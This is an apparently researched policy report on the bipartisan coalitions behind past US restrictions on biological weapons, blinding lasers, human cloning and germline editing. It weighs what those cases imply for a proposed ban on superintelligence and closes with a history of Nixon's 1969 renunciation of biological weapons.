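# Bipartisan Coalitions Behind Past Technology Bans and What They Imply for Restricting Superintelligence

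## The four technologies and how to tell a bipartisan coalition

Biological weapons, lasers built to blind people, human cloning and inheritable changes to human DNA are four technologies that governments have tried to ban outright rather than regulate. The restrictions date from the 1970s to the 2010s and take different legal forms. In the United States, politicians from both major parties played some part in all of them, but it is harder to establish who contributed, and how much, than one would think from the final votes. This history is now relevant to AI because some people want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, and an American law banning it would almost certainly need votes from both parties.

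A ban is a legal prohibition with no end date, in a treaty, statute or binding policy. A moratorium is a prohibition meant to end or be reviewed on a set date or once stated conditions are met. People often use the two words interchangeably. The difference matters politically because supporters of a moratorium have to win again every time it runs out, rather than only once as with a ban.

### The technologies and their restrictions

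A biological weapon consists of an agent and a way of delivering it, according to *Biological weapons*, an explainer from the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). The agent is a disease-causing organism, such as the smallpox virus, or a toxin, such as ricin. Past programmes built bombs, missiles and aircraft spray tanks to spread them.

A blinding laser is a weapon whose beam permanently destroys eyesight. Armies also use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and those can injure eyes by accident, so the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The technology was nearly ready for battlefield use when diplomats took it up. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) described an American system mounted on an M16 rifle that could blind at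 up to a kilometre, although its stated purpose was to jam enemy optics.

To make a cloned embryo, a scientist replaces an egg's nucleus with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, which holds the donor's DNA. The egg can then develop into an early embryo with almost the same genes as that donor. Dolly the sheep, the best-known cloned animal, was the only live birth from 277 cloned embryos, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Cloning Fact Sheet*. Reproductive cloning means creating a cloned human embryo to bring a child to birth. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, means creating one for study or treatment, usually to extract stem cells, without starting a pregnancy. The laboratory steps for both are the same until someone decides whether to place the embryo in a womb.

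A germline edit changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so any resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. Editing a patient's blood cells, by contrast, affects only that patient. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) describes renewed calls for rules after reports in 2018 that children had been born from edited embryos. The argument over bans is mostly about starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

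| Technology | Main restriction | Date | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Opened for signature April 1972; in force March 1975 | Treaty (a ban) |
| Blinding lasers | Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Adopted October 1995; US ratification January 2009 | Treaty (a ban), which followed a Pentagon policy of September 1995 |
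| Human reproductive cloning | No federal ban: the House passed a bill, but Congress never enacted one | House vote July 2001 | No federal statute; some US states and many other countries have statutes of their own |
| Human germline editing | Clause that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications for trials | First enacted December 2015; renewed since | Rider on a spending bill (a moratorium) |

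The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to a permanent and general prohibition. It has 189 member states and no end date, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, but a member may still withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

*CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation*, from the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, traces the germline editing clause to the government-wide spending bill of December 2015. More than ten years later, the clause appeared again as Section 734 of the House spending bill for fiscal 2027, according to FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1*.

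### How the United States makes a restriction

The quickest way is for the executive branch to restrict itself. On 1 September 1995, Secretary of Defense William Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently. Congress did not vote on the policy. But a later president or secretary can usually reverse such a policy in the same way, and it binds only the government, not private laboratories or companies.

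A statute, which binds everyone, must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both chambers to override a veto. The Senate is the hard part because a minority there can use the filibuster to delay or prevent a vote. *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate* (Phillips, 2026) explains that most legislation therefore needs 60 of the 100 senators to advance. Republicans held 53 seats when Phillips wrote in July 2026, so a bill that every one of them supported still needed seven votes from outside the party. The threshold may not last, because President Trump wants Senate Republicans to abolish it. Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026) reported that some senators had begun putting their positions in writing under that pressure.

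Treaties have a higher threshold and do not go through the House. The president sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee considers it before the full Senate votes on whether to give its "advice and consent". Approval takes two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present and the parties are split 53–47, at least 14 votes must come from the smaller party. Only after Senate approval can the president ratify the treaty, which formally commits the country.

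Ratification can be very slow even when there is little opposition. President Clinton submitted the blinding laser protocol in January 1997, in his *Message to the Senate Transmitting Conventional Weapons Convention Protocols* (1997). The committee approved it in July 2008 and the Senate that September, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves Pacts Regulating Conventional Arms*. The United States ratified it in January 2009, twelve years after Clinton's message.

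A rider is a policy clause attached to a spending bill. It typically begins "None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to", the wording that ERLC (2023), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, quoted from the germline clause. This kind of rider stops officials from spending money on a task, which can also stop private parties who need those officials' permission. It creates no crime, and it lapses with its bill unless Congress renews it.

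Riders have a political advantage because a legislator who dislikes one clause may have to vote against an agency's whole budget to defeat it. One rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, has since 1996 barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. A late budget doesn't necessarily end a rider, because stopgap spending bills ordinarily carry the old conditions forward. Congress often relies on stopgaps. Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that at the end of November 2026, neither chamber had finished work on the 12 annual spending bills, and federal funding was due to expire on 11 December.

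### Cross-party and cross-ideological coalitions

The word "bipartisan" can refer to two different features of a coalition. A cross-party coalition includes a substantial share of the elected members of both major parties. A cross-ideological coalition joins groups with opposed general outlooks, such as anti-abortion groups and left-wing critics of biotechnology, whatever their party.

Many coalitions cross party lines without uniting ideological opposites. For much of the twentieth century the Democratic Party included many conservative Southerners, and when they voted with conservative Republicans, the coalition was cross-party but its members held similar views. Shared local interests can also produce such coalitions. Good Authority, a political science website, notes that farm-state senators crossed party lines after the First World War to get support for agriculture.

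A bill can also have support from across the political spectrum outside Congress and still get a party-line vote. For example, an anti-abortion group and a left-wing group critical of biotechnology companies might both lobby for a cloning bill that only Republicans vote for. A single party can also contain a wide range of opinion. A bill that passed on Democratic votes alone in 1970 might have united Southern conservatives with Northern liberals.

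The kind of breadth that matters depends on the coalition's goal. Cross-party support gets a bill to 60 votes in the Senate, or a treaty to two-thirds. Cross-ideological support can widen the pressure on legislators, but allies who want a ban for different reasons may disagree about what to ban.

### The crossing rate

We can measure "a substantial share" with the crossing rate, which is the percentage of a party's voting members who vote against their own party's majority.

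In an invented chamber, Party A has 55 members and Party B has 45. Party A votes 44 to 11 for a bill. Five members of Party B are absent, and the rest vote 28 to 12 against. The bill passes, 56 to 39. Party A's crossing rate is 11 out of 55, or 20 percent. Party B's is 12 out of 40, or 30 percent, because the calculation excludes absent members.

The crossing rate measures division within a party, not support for a bill. If Party B had instead voted 22 to 18 *for* the bill, its crossing rate would be 18 out of 40, or 45 percent, but the crossers would be the bill's opponents. If every member of both parties had voted yes, both rates would be zero despite the unanimous support. The rate is therefore most informative about bipartisanship when the two party majorities are on opposite sides.

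Such votes are now the norm. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) found that party majorities opposed each other on 85.3 percent of recorded votes in 2025, up from the previous record of 74.6 percent in 2023. On those votes, the average Republican stayed with the party 95 percent of the time in the House and 96 percent in the Senate, and the average Democrat did so 93 and 92 percent of the time, suggesting that members ordinarily cross party lines on roughly 4 to 8 percent of them. The Senate figures probably exaggerate party discipline somewhat, since they include many near-automatic votes on nominations. A bill backed by all 53 Republicans would need seven more votes, or 15 percent of the other side's 47 senators, which is about twice the usual crossing rate. A treaty would need 14 more, or 30 percent.

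### Why unanimous votes are weak evidence

The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention by 90 votes to none, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 1117*. That doesn't prove that a broad coalition brought the treaty about. A unanimous vote comes at the end of a process, and it doesn't distinguish senators who pushed the issue for years from those who had only just heard of it. We would also expect a unanimous vote if most senators didn't care.

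Unrecorded votes are worse evidence of a coalition, because they don't even show who was there. According to the Congressional Record (2008) for 23 September, the Senate approved the blinding laser protocol without debate, after Senator Robert Menendez asked for a single vote on 17 items, most of them extradition, legal assistance and tax agreements. Senators stood for a head count, and the presiding officer announced that two-thirds had voted in favour, but the Record gives neither names nor totals. A House committee also took an unrecorded vote, by voice, when it restored the germline clause to a spending bill in June 2019, according to Wagner in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*.

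Finding out who built a coalition requires looking at what happened before the final vote, including who drafted the text, who wrote to the president, who held hearings and which opponents changed their minds. A close recorded vote is more useful than a unanimous one because the losing side had some reason to hold out. The House passed its cloning bill in 2001 by 265 to 162, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 302*, a margin that at least leaves a party breakdown worth examining.

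### How far the parties have moved apart

The four cases also span a large change in Congress. Political scientists usually measure it with DW-NOMINATE, a method that uses recorded votes to place each legislator on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Members who often vote together get similar scores, and the method makes scores comparable across decades.

Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* used these scores to compare the Congress of 1971–72 with that of 2021–22. In 1971–72, 144 House Republicans scored to the left of the chamber's most conservative Democrat, and 52 House Democrats scored to the right of its most liberal Republican. That makes 196 people in a 435-seat chamber, a little under half. In 2021–22 there were none. The overlap ended in the House in 2002 and in the Senate in 2004.

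Counting overlap this way is flawed because a single unusually conservative Democrat can put dozens of Republicans in the overlap zone. The distance between party averages doesn't have this problem, and it shows much the same trend. In the House, it grew from about 0.56 to about 0.89 over the same fifty years, mostly because Republicans moved right. In the Senate, it was above 0.9 by October 2025, according to Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isnt new but statistically its members disagree more* (2025).

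The early 1970s, when the Biological Weapons Convention reached the Senate, were also unusual, because the parties were more mixed than they had often been. *Polarization lost* (2022) describes an earlier peak in polarization between about 1890 and 1910. The House voted on cloning in 2001, just as the last overlap between the parties in that chamber was disappearing. The Senate's approval of the laser protocol and the first germline rider both came after that overlap was gone.

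In 1974 a senator could find members of the other party with similar voting records, so a cross-party coalition did not need to include people who were far apart ideologically. Since 2004 every such coalition has had to, at least as measured on the main liberal–conservative scale. But that scale mostly reflects disputes over the economy and the role of government, so a legislator's place on it may be a poor guide to their views on embryos, weapons or AI.

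## Three views of what the past bans show for superintelligence

People who argue about superintelligence draw different lessons from past bans. The most hopeful lesson, which we can call the precedent view, is that societies have refused dangerous technologies before, even profitable ones, when people of opposed politics agreed that they didn't want them. Opponents of a ban lean towards the value view, that those cases don't carry over because governments gave up things of little use, while AI is worth a great deal. The conditions view, which draws much of its material from scholars of arms control, is that broad agreement helps only if the ban is narrowly defined, officials inside the government support it, and there is some way to detect cheating.

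Most of the people below argue from only one or two of the four cases. Some start from the downsides of an AI ban and use history only indirectly.

### The precedent view

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Most people call this a ban, although strictly it is a moratorium.

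Tegmark uses history to answer people who think superintelligence is inevitable because it would bring so much profit and power. "We've stopped a lot of very profitable tech before," he said in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). As an example, he asked his interviewer to imagine how much money someone could make by cloning people and improving their DNA. Yet nobody sells human clones. Tegmark said this was because scientists and the public discussed the idea in the 1970s and found it "disgusting", partly because humanity might lose control over its own species. Cloning acquired a stigma, and bans followed, though Congress did not pass one.

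In this account, moral judgement largely restrains a technology before the law bans it. That would explain why advocates want support from people who agree on little else. If only one political camp objects to a technology, the other camp can dismiss the objection as partisan.

In a November 2025 debate with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes a ban, Tegmark said that members of his coalition had signed the statement for many different reasons, from national security to religious ideas of human dignity (transcript in Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). He didn't consider this a weakness, and he had kept the wording vague on purpose. He compared this approach to the banning of child pornography. In his telling, people first agreed that it should be illegal, and that agreement created the political will for experts to settle the age limit and other details. He expects the same sequence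 for superintelligence.

Tegmark also explained why he wouldn't wait for accidents, as societies usually do. With cars, people learned from the deaths and then introduced seat belts and speed limits. He thinks this method stops working once a technology is so powerful that even one mistake would be unacceptable, which is why nobody is allowed to buy a hydrogen bomb, even if they promise to pay for any damage. He puts superintelligence above that threshold and most AI below it. In his view, a ban would sacrifice little, because companies could go on building "controllable tools" such as protein-folding programs and self-driving cars.

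Tegmark expects China to cooperate out of self-interest, since the Communist Party would not let a company build something that might overthrow it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argued more broadly in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But he was drawing on his experience with nuclear weapons, which countries did build.

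The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, uses precedent more cautiously. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher (2025) listed the biological and chemical weapons conventions among partial precedents for a treaty. He told his audience not to infer that such a treaty would be normal or easy. He claimed only that governments have done similar things, including making some research illegal, so nobody should dismiss the idea as crazy from the start.

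Scher then listed several differences. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most AI. The improvements that make AI more useful also make it more dangerous. And people don't yet universally see AI as dangerous, the way they see germ weapons and nerve gas. Another difference, however, favours a ban. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its rivals, but a country that builds a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) would destroy itself along with everyone else.

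MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), cites one of the four cases, the blinding laser protocol, as a precedent for stopping a dangerous technology before it exists. It contrasts the protocol with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tried to contain an existing weapon and did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring it.

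But they borrow only the idea of banning something in advance, because they consider the protocol's wording too weak to copy. The protocol prohibits using or transferring the lasers, and doesn't stop a country from testing one or making one by accident. Since they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, their draft goes much further and also prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards it.

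Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty did not exist in 2025. They expect it to grow once leaders understand the danger, and they propose starting with less demanding steps. They also point out that people who don't worry about misalignment might support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, misuse or international instability. Like Tegmark, they are relying on people to support the same measure for different reasons.

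### Human Rights Watch's case from blinding lasers

The most detailed argument from any of the four bans predates the current debate and concerns a different kind of AI. Human Rights Watch wrote the memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* in 2015 for diplomats discussing "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It wanted a treaty against these weapons, and its main evidence that states could agree on one was that they had banned blinding lasers twenty years earlier, when those lasers were also still in development.

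The memorandum draws five parallels. One is public revulsion, which has some basis in international law through the Martens Clause, dating to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. Under this clause, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war when no treaty covers a particular weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a separate legal test or only a guide to interpreting other rules. Either way, delegates could use it to make a respectable argument that a weapon was unacceptable because people found it abhorrent. Another parallel is danger to civilians, which delegates raised repeatedly in the laser negotiations, even though much of the concern was about blinded soldiers.

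The parallel about proliferation depends less on conscience, because an army could want to stop a weapon from spreading without any humanitarian motive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. According to the report of a 1991 ICRC expert meeting, rich countries could keep the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped convince militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the lasers than if everybody did.

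States also disagreed about the existing law. India and Sweden thought it already prohibited deliberate blinding, while Argentina complained that no treaty regulated laser weapons. All three wanted a new protocol anyway. India wanted to confirm the prohibition, Sweden to remove other countries' doubts, and Argentina to fill a gap. This is probably the memorandum's best example of allies supporting the same text for different reasons.

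The last parallel is the fear that a ban would hold back legitimate technology. Japan wanted to protect lasers used for guidance and measurement, and the United States wanted to protect those used for targeting, range-finding and interfering with enemy optics. The protocol's narrow wording satisfied both countries. Human Rights Watch argues that they were right to accept it, because armies kept developing laser guidance and laser eye surgery became routine. It concludes that governments can ban one dangerous use of a technology and leave the rest alone. It also suggests that stigma may help explain why, by its account, no country had used blinding lasers in war, not even one outside the protocol.

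Human Rights Watch acknowledges two important differences between the cases. Fully autonomous weapons are a broad class rather than a particular type of weapon like blinding lasers. They might also transform warfare, whereas blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition" to it. Human Rights Watch concludes that the greater danger makes a ban more urgent. That seems to be a good reason to want a ban, but it is less clearly a reason to expect one, because generals would be far more reluctant to give up a revolutionary weapon than a marginal one. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can make a similar point about its economic value.

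### The value view

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank. When an open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to pause work on advanced AI, he wrote in *The Sky Is Not Falling* that comparing systems like GPT-4 to human cloning and eugenics was "both outrageous and unfounded".

Castro thinks advocates of a ban overestimate the danger and underestimate the loss. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), which summarizes one of his articles, says that the proposals "rest on speculation, not evidence". It describes current AI as powerful tools already driving breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research, and says a ban would stop that progress and weaken the country's economy and security. Castro would rather monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems.

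Castro disputes Tegmark's lesson as well as his choice of cases. He reads history as showing that countries that restrict inquiry fall behind, while those that embrace new tools lead. In September 2026, when two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence, he added in ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable AI could lower costs for American families, and that politicians say they care about affordability.

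Some of the best evidence for the value view comes from people who want a ban. Scher compared AI with the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the Montreal Protocol. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion at the time, he said, while Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is the size of a market and the second is the market value of a company. Scher guessed that the AI industry was roughly thirty times larger than the chemical market. Even then, opponents of an AI ban would have much more to lose and much more money to spend fighting it.

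A sceptic could therefore explain broad coalitions by low stakes. If hardly anyone wants a technology, banning it makes few enemies, so politicians in both parties can support the ban with little risk. The low stakes would explain both the ban and its broad support, and we could learn little from either about a technology with rich companies and hundreds of millions of users behind it. The same politicians might well split if the ban threatened jobs in their districts or a large part of their constituents' savings.

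Ball's objections are more about what a ban on AI would do. He is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser. According to Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball first responded to Tegmark's statement by saying that any workable version of it "would not feel nice to sign".

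In the debate, Ball argued that a statute has to define superintelligence, and he expected any definition to catch systems that people would want. He described an AI that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and become better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and wouldn't pose the risks that worry Tegmark. Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence, because it could require companies to show that their systems meet safety standards, as drug companies must do for their products. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime. The bans on cloning and blinding lasers differ from it because they have no approval process.

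Ball also worries about who would control the research. He argues that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly, perhaps as a cartel run by several governments. When the moderator asked for his nightmare scenario, he named tyranny rather than losing a race to China.

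He also gave a reason to distrust a broad coalition. Ball wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote on whether each new AI model was likely to take over the world, but the results wouldn't worry him, because he would expect all nine justices to vote no. A panel of union representatives and other interested parties, who could also consider whether the model would destroy jobs, might block a useful and harmless system. Ball predicted that many signatories had much vaguer concerns than Tegmark's. If he is right, each new ally brings another reason to restrict AI, and the eventual ban could cover far more than superintelligence.

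This disagreement is partly about probabilities, which the history of past bans cannot settle. Ball put the chance of AI causing an extinction-scale catastrophe at well under 1 percent, perhaps 0.01 percent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control of AI without regulation at over 90 percent. Ball accepts that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, since even bankrupting OpenAI would not cover the damage from a pandemic. He prefers controls at physical bottlenecks, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, to controls on AI models themselves.

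In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a moratorium would work, although they think humans would probably lose control if AI systems took over AI research at full speed. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think a superintelligence would have enormous military value because a country that controlled one could dominate every other country.

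That value undermines the usual plan for a moratorium, in which countries stop once tests reveal a hazardous ability such as hacking. Armed forces want hazardous abilities, so such a result would give them a reason to continue. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a treaty without verification would be "toothless", because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. They expect countries to break their promises unless someone threatens force.

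Their alternative, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on such threats. Countries deter each other from racing ahead because each knows that rivals could sabotage its AI projects through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. But the moratorium they reject is a voluntary one that nobody can check. Scher and colleagues propose inspections and enforcement for much the same reasons, so the two groups disagree less on this than they appear to.

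### The conditions view

Political scientists who study arms control tend to ask why some agreements worked and others failed or never happened. In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines. They concluded that the newer campaign was unlikely to succeed with its existing strategy because it had copied the earlier ones too closely. Lasers and landmines are objects that a treaty can name, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can build into many different weapons. Rosert and Sauer therefore recommended requiring human control rather than banning a category of weapon.

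This is close to a direct reply to Human Rights Watch, which had noticed the same difference but thought the precedent still held. Superintelligence has a similar problem because it is a level of ability, and nobody can identify the component that makes a system superintelligent.

The laser negotiations also show how a narrow definition can win over government officials. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States had already invested in blinding laser technology. U.S. delegates pledged to accept the emerging consensus as long as the protocol did not restrict lasers designed for other purposes. The Pentagon could therefore give up one use of lasers and keep the uses it valued more. On the conditions view, that bargain mattered at least as much as the breadth of public support, because the officials who would have used the weapon no longer had a strong reason to oppose the ban.

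It is less clear whose consent would matter for superintelligence. Private companies are building it, as Scher says, so agreement from the armed forces might not be enough. Tegmark thinks a growing number of American national security officials see superintelligence as a threat, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect the military to want it. Tegmark and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree about what these officials will decide, but they all assume the decision would matter a great deal.

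The best-known theory about detection comes from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals who both cut their weapons by the same amount could keep the same balance of power and avoid the expense of an arms race, yet countries seldom make such deals. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the inspections needed to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. An inspector who counts missiles learns where they are, which could help the other side attack them.

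A deal therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that it is unsafe. Sometimes this is impossible, because even the least intrusive inspection that would catch a cheat reveals too much. Rivals may then go on arming even if both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in great-power competition before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in the dispute over Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

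Negotiators worked around the difficulty of verifying compliance in several treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as models. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain former missile factories, and X-ray some of them, but they couldn't go inside the factories, so the checks revealed little.

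Scher thinks inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily, but he calls verifying a ban on AI research one of the weak points in MIRI's plan. Scher and colleagues also list leaks of sensitive information through inspections among the drawbacks of their treaty, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Blinding lasers fit both the value view and the conditions view, since the weapon was not very important and the ban's text was narrow. The two views differ on valuable technologies. On the value view, a government won't ban something that powerful groups want, however careful the text is. On the conditions view, it might, if the text protects the most valuable uses and inspectors can tell those uses from the forbidden one. The conditions view also implies that a very broad coalition can fail. Hundreds of legislators may dislike the same thing and still pass no law, or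 pass one that nobody can enforce.

### Five questions that divide the views

The history of the four bans can help us choose between these views on five questions.

1. **Did coalitions cause the bans?** If Tegmark is right, a broad alliance should appear before officials commit themselves, and some opponents should change their minds because of it. The value view predicts that support will broaden mainly after the decision, or after the technology has lost its defenders. Letters, hearings and dated policy decisions can show which came first.

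2. **Do governments ban only technologies that few people want?** We can look at whether an army had a budget for the weapon, or whether companies, scientists or patients were asking for the procedure, just before the ban. One clear case of a government banning something over the objections of a strong and well-organized group of users would be a serious problem for the value view.

3. **Can allies with different reasons agree on what to ban?** Tegmark expects the details to follow once there is enough political will, while Ball expects the details to expose the disagreements. The test is whether an alliance held together when its members had to choose between a narrow text and a broad one, and whether anyone preferred no law to the wrong law.

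4. **Can a weak legal form last?** If stigma does most of the work, a departmental policy or a yearly spending clause might restrain people almost as well as a treaty. If low value is the explanation, weak restrictions should survive only until somebody has a reason to remove them. The useful evidence is how often opponents tried to remove a restriction, how close they came, and whether demand for the technology had grown in the meantime.

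5. **Do people obey the bans?** Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma can influence even countries outside a treaty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to cheat when a weapon is useful and nobody can check. We would need to know who broke each ban, how long the violation stayed secret and how it came to light. An absence of known violations is much better evidence where someone was in a position to find them.

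## How a president gave up biological weapons and both parties approved

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, more than two years before there was a treaty to sign and five years before the Senate approved one. He acted without a vote in Congress. If a coalition caused this ban, it must have done so by influencing Nixon and a fairly small group of advisers over the preceding months. Many of their memos are now public, as are the minutes of the meeting where they debated the decision, so we can see what worried them and when.

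The programme they were discussing was small. According to the minutes, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Nixon that the agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year. Wheeler measured the stockpile in pounds, not tons, and said that no other country in the "free world" had such a programme.

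### An outcry that was mostly about chemicals

At the time, almost everyone discussed chemical and biological weapons together, as "CBW", and public anger was mostly about chemical weapons. American forces in Vietnam were using tear gas in combat and spraying herbicides to clear forests and destroy crops. Critics thought this violated the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits using poison gas or germ weapons in war but not owning them. The United States had signed the Protocol, but the Senate had never approved it.

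Scientists were among the first to complain. *The Ban on Biological Weapons* (Ramsden, 1971), a thesis by an Army major, describes a petition that 5,000 scientists, including 22 Nobel laureates, sent to President Lyndon Johnson in February 1967. They wanted tighter restraints and a White House study of the whole policy. But when a magazine surveyed 1,800 scientists and engineers that month, 89 percent approved of further research and development on these weapons, and 35 percent thought the military should use lethal ones in some cases.

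On 13 March 1968, an Air Force jet testing a spray of the nerve agent VX at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, released some of it too high. The wind carried it into valleys as far as 45 miles away, and within four days more than 6,000 sheep were dead. The Army at first denied responsibility. Utah's senators, the Democrat Frank Moss and the Republican Wallace Bennett, both demanded an investigation.

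Congress paid much closer attention in 1969. Richard McCarthy, a House Democrat from New York, became interested after watching an NBC broadcast in February. He and 23 colleagues asked the Army for a briefing, and when he couldn't get answers to many of his questions, he began his own investigation. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, records a New York Times editorial of 7 April that urged Congress to take down the "Please Do Not Disturb" sign from the weapons programme.

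On 30 April the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a closed hearing with one witness, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. Meselson had studied these weapons in 1963 as a consultant to the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and had visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological research centre in Maryland. The hearing transcript, *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1969), lists six Democratic senators and two Republicans as present, with McCarthy as a guest. The senators were not yet campaigning for a ban. The chairman, the Arkansas Democrat J. William Fulbright, said he had called the hearing "to inform an ignorant person", meaning himself, and he stopped a colleague who wanted to discuss what to do. Senator Stuart Symington, another Democrat, asked whether Meselson was recommending that the United States develop nothing while the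 Soviets went ahead. Meselson replied that he would want some kinds of research to continue.

In May the Army announced a plan to send 27,000 tons of old chemical agents by rail from Colorado to the New Jersey coast and sink most of them at sea. Members of Congress and state officials protested until the Army postponed it. In July the press reported that a nerve gas leak had injured 24 Americans on Okinawa, which was how the Japanese public learned that the United States stored the gas there.

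Neither these incidents nor the one at Dugway involved a biological weapon. The public was revolted by nerve gas, but the government gave up biological weapons, which makes it harder to argue that public revulsion at germ warfare produced the ban.

### Laird asks for a review

On the day Meselson testified, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird, a former Republican congressman, wrote to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to ask for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Laird was worried about how the programmes were organized, about national policy, and about the government's "public posture". According to a footnote in the published text of *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969), Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared these concerns, and on 23 May he advised Nixon to order a study, partly because of "increasing public concern and attention".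 The resulting order, NSSM 59, directed the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the science adviser and the disarmament agency to examine issues ranging from the Soviet threat to tear gas.

Ramsden, who was working without the classified papers, concluded in 1971 that Nixon had ordered the review mainly because of pressure from Congress, and that there would have been no impetus for it without critics like McCarthy. The declassified documents support him in part. Kissinger did cite public concern, and Laird obviously had it in mind. But Ramsden considered the gas shipments perhaps the most important event of 1969, and Laird had asked for the review before the uproar over them began. Laird can't have been responding to Meselson's closed hearing either. By then he had seen only a television programme, some hostile newspaper coverage and questions from two dozen members of the House. This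 modest pressure was enough to get a review from a defence secretary who had his own reasons for wanting one. Months later he reminded a subordinate of his role in a handwritten note, quoted in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* listing of the declassified papers, "As you know I requested this study and I'm most interested in it".

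The pressure grew while officials worked on the study. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut all $16 million the Pentagon wanted for research and development on offensive chemical and biological weapons. The vote is better evidence of broad opposition than McCarthy's campaign, because the Pentagon could normally expect that committee's support.

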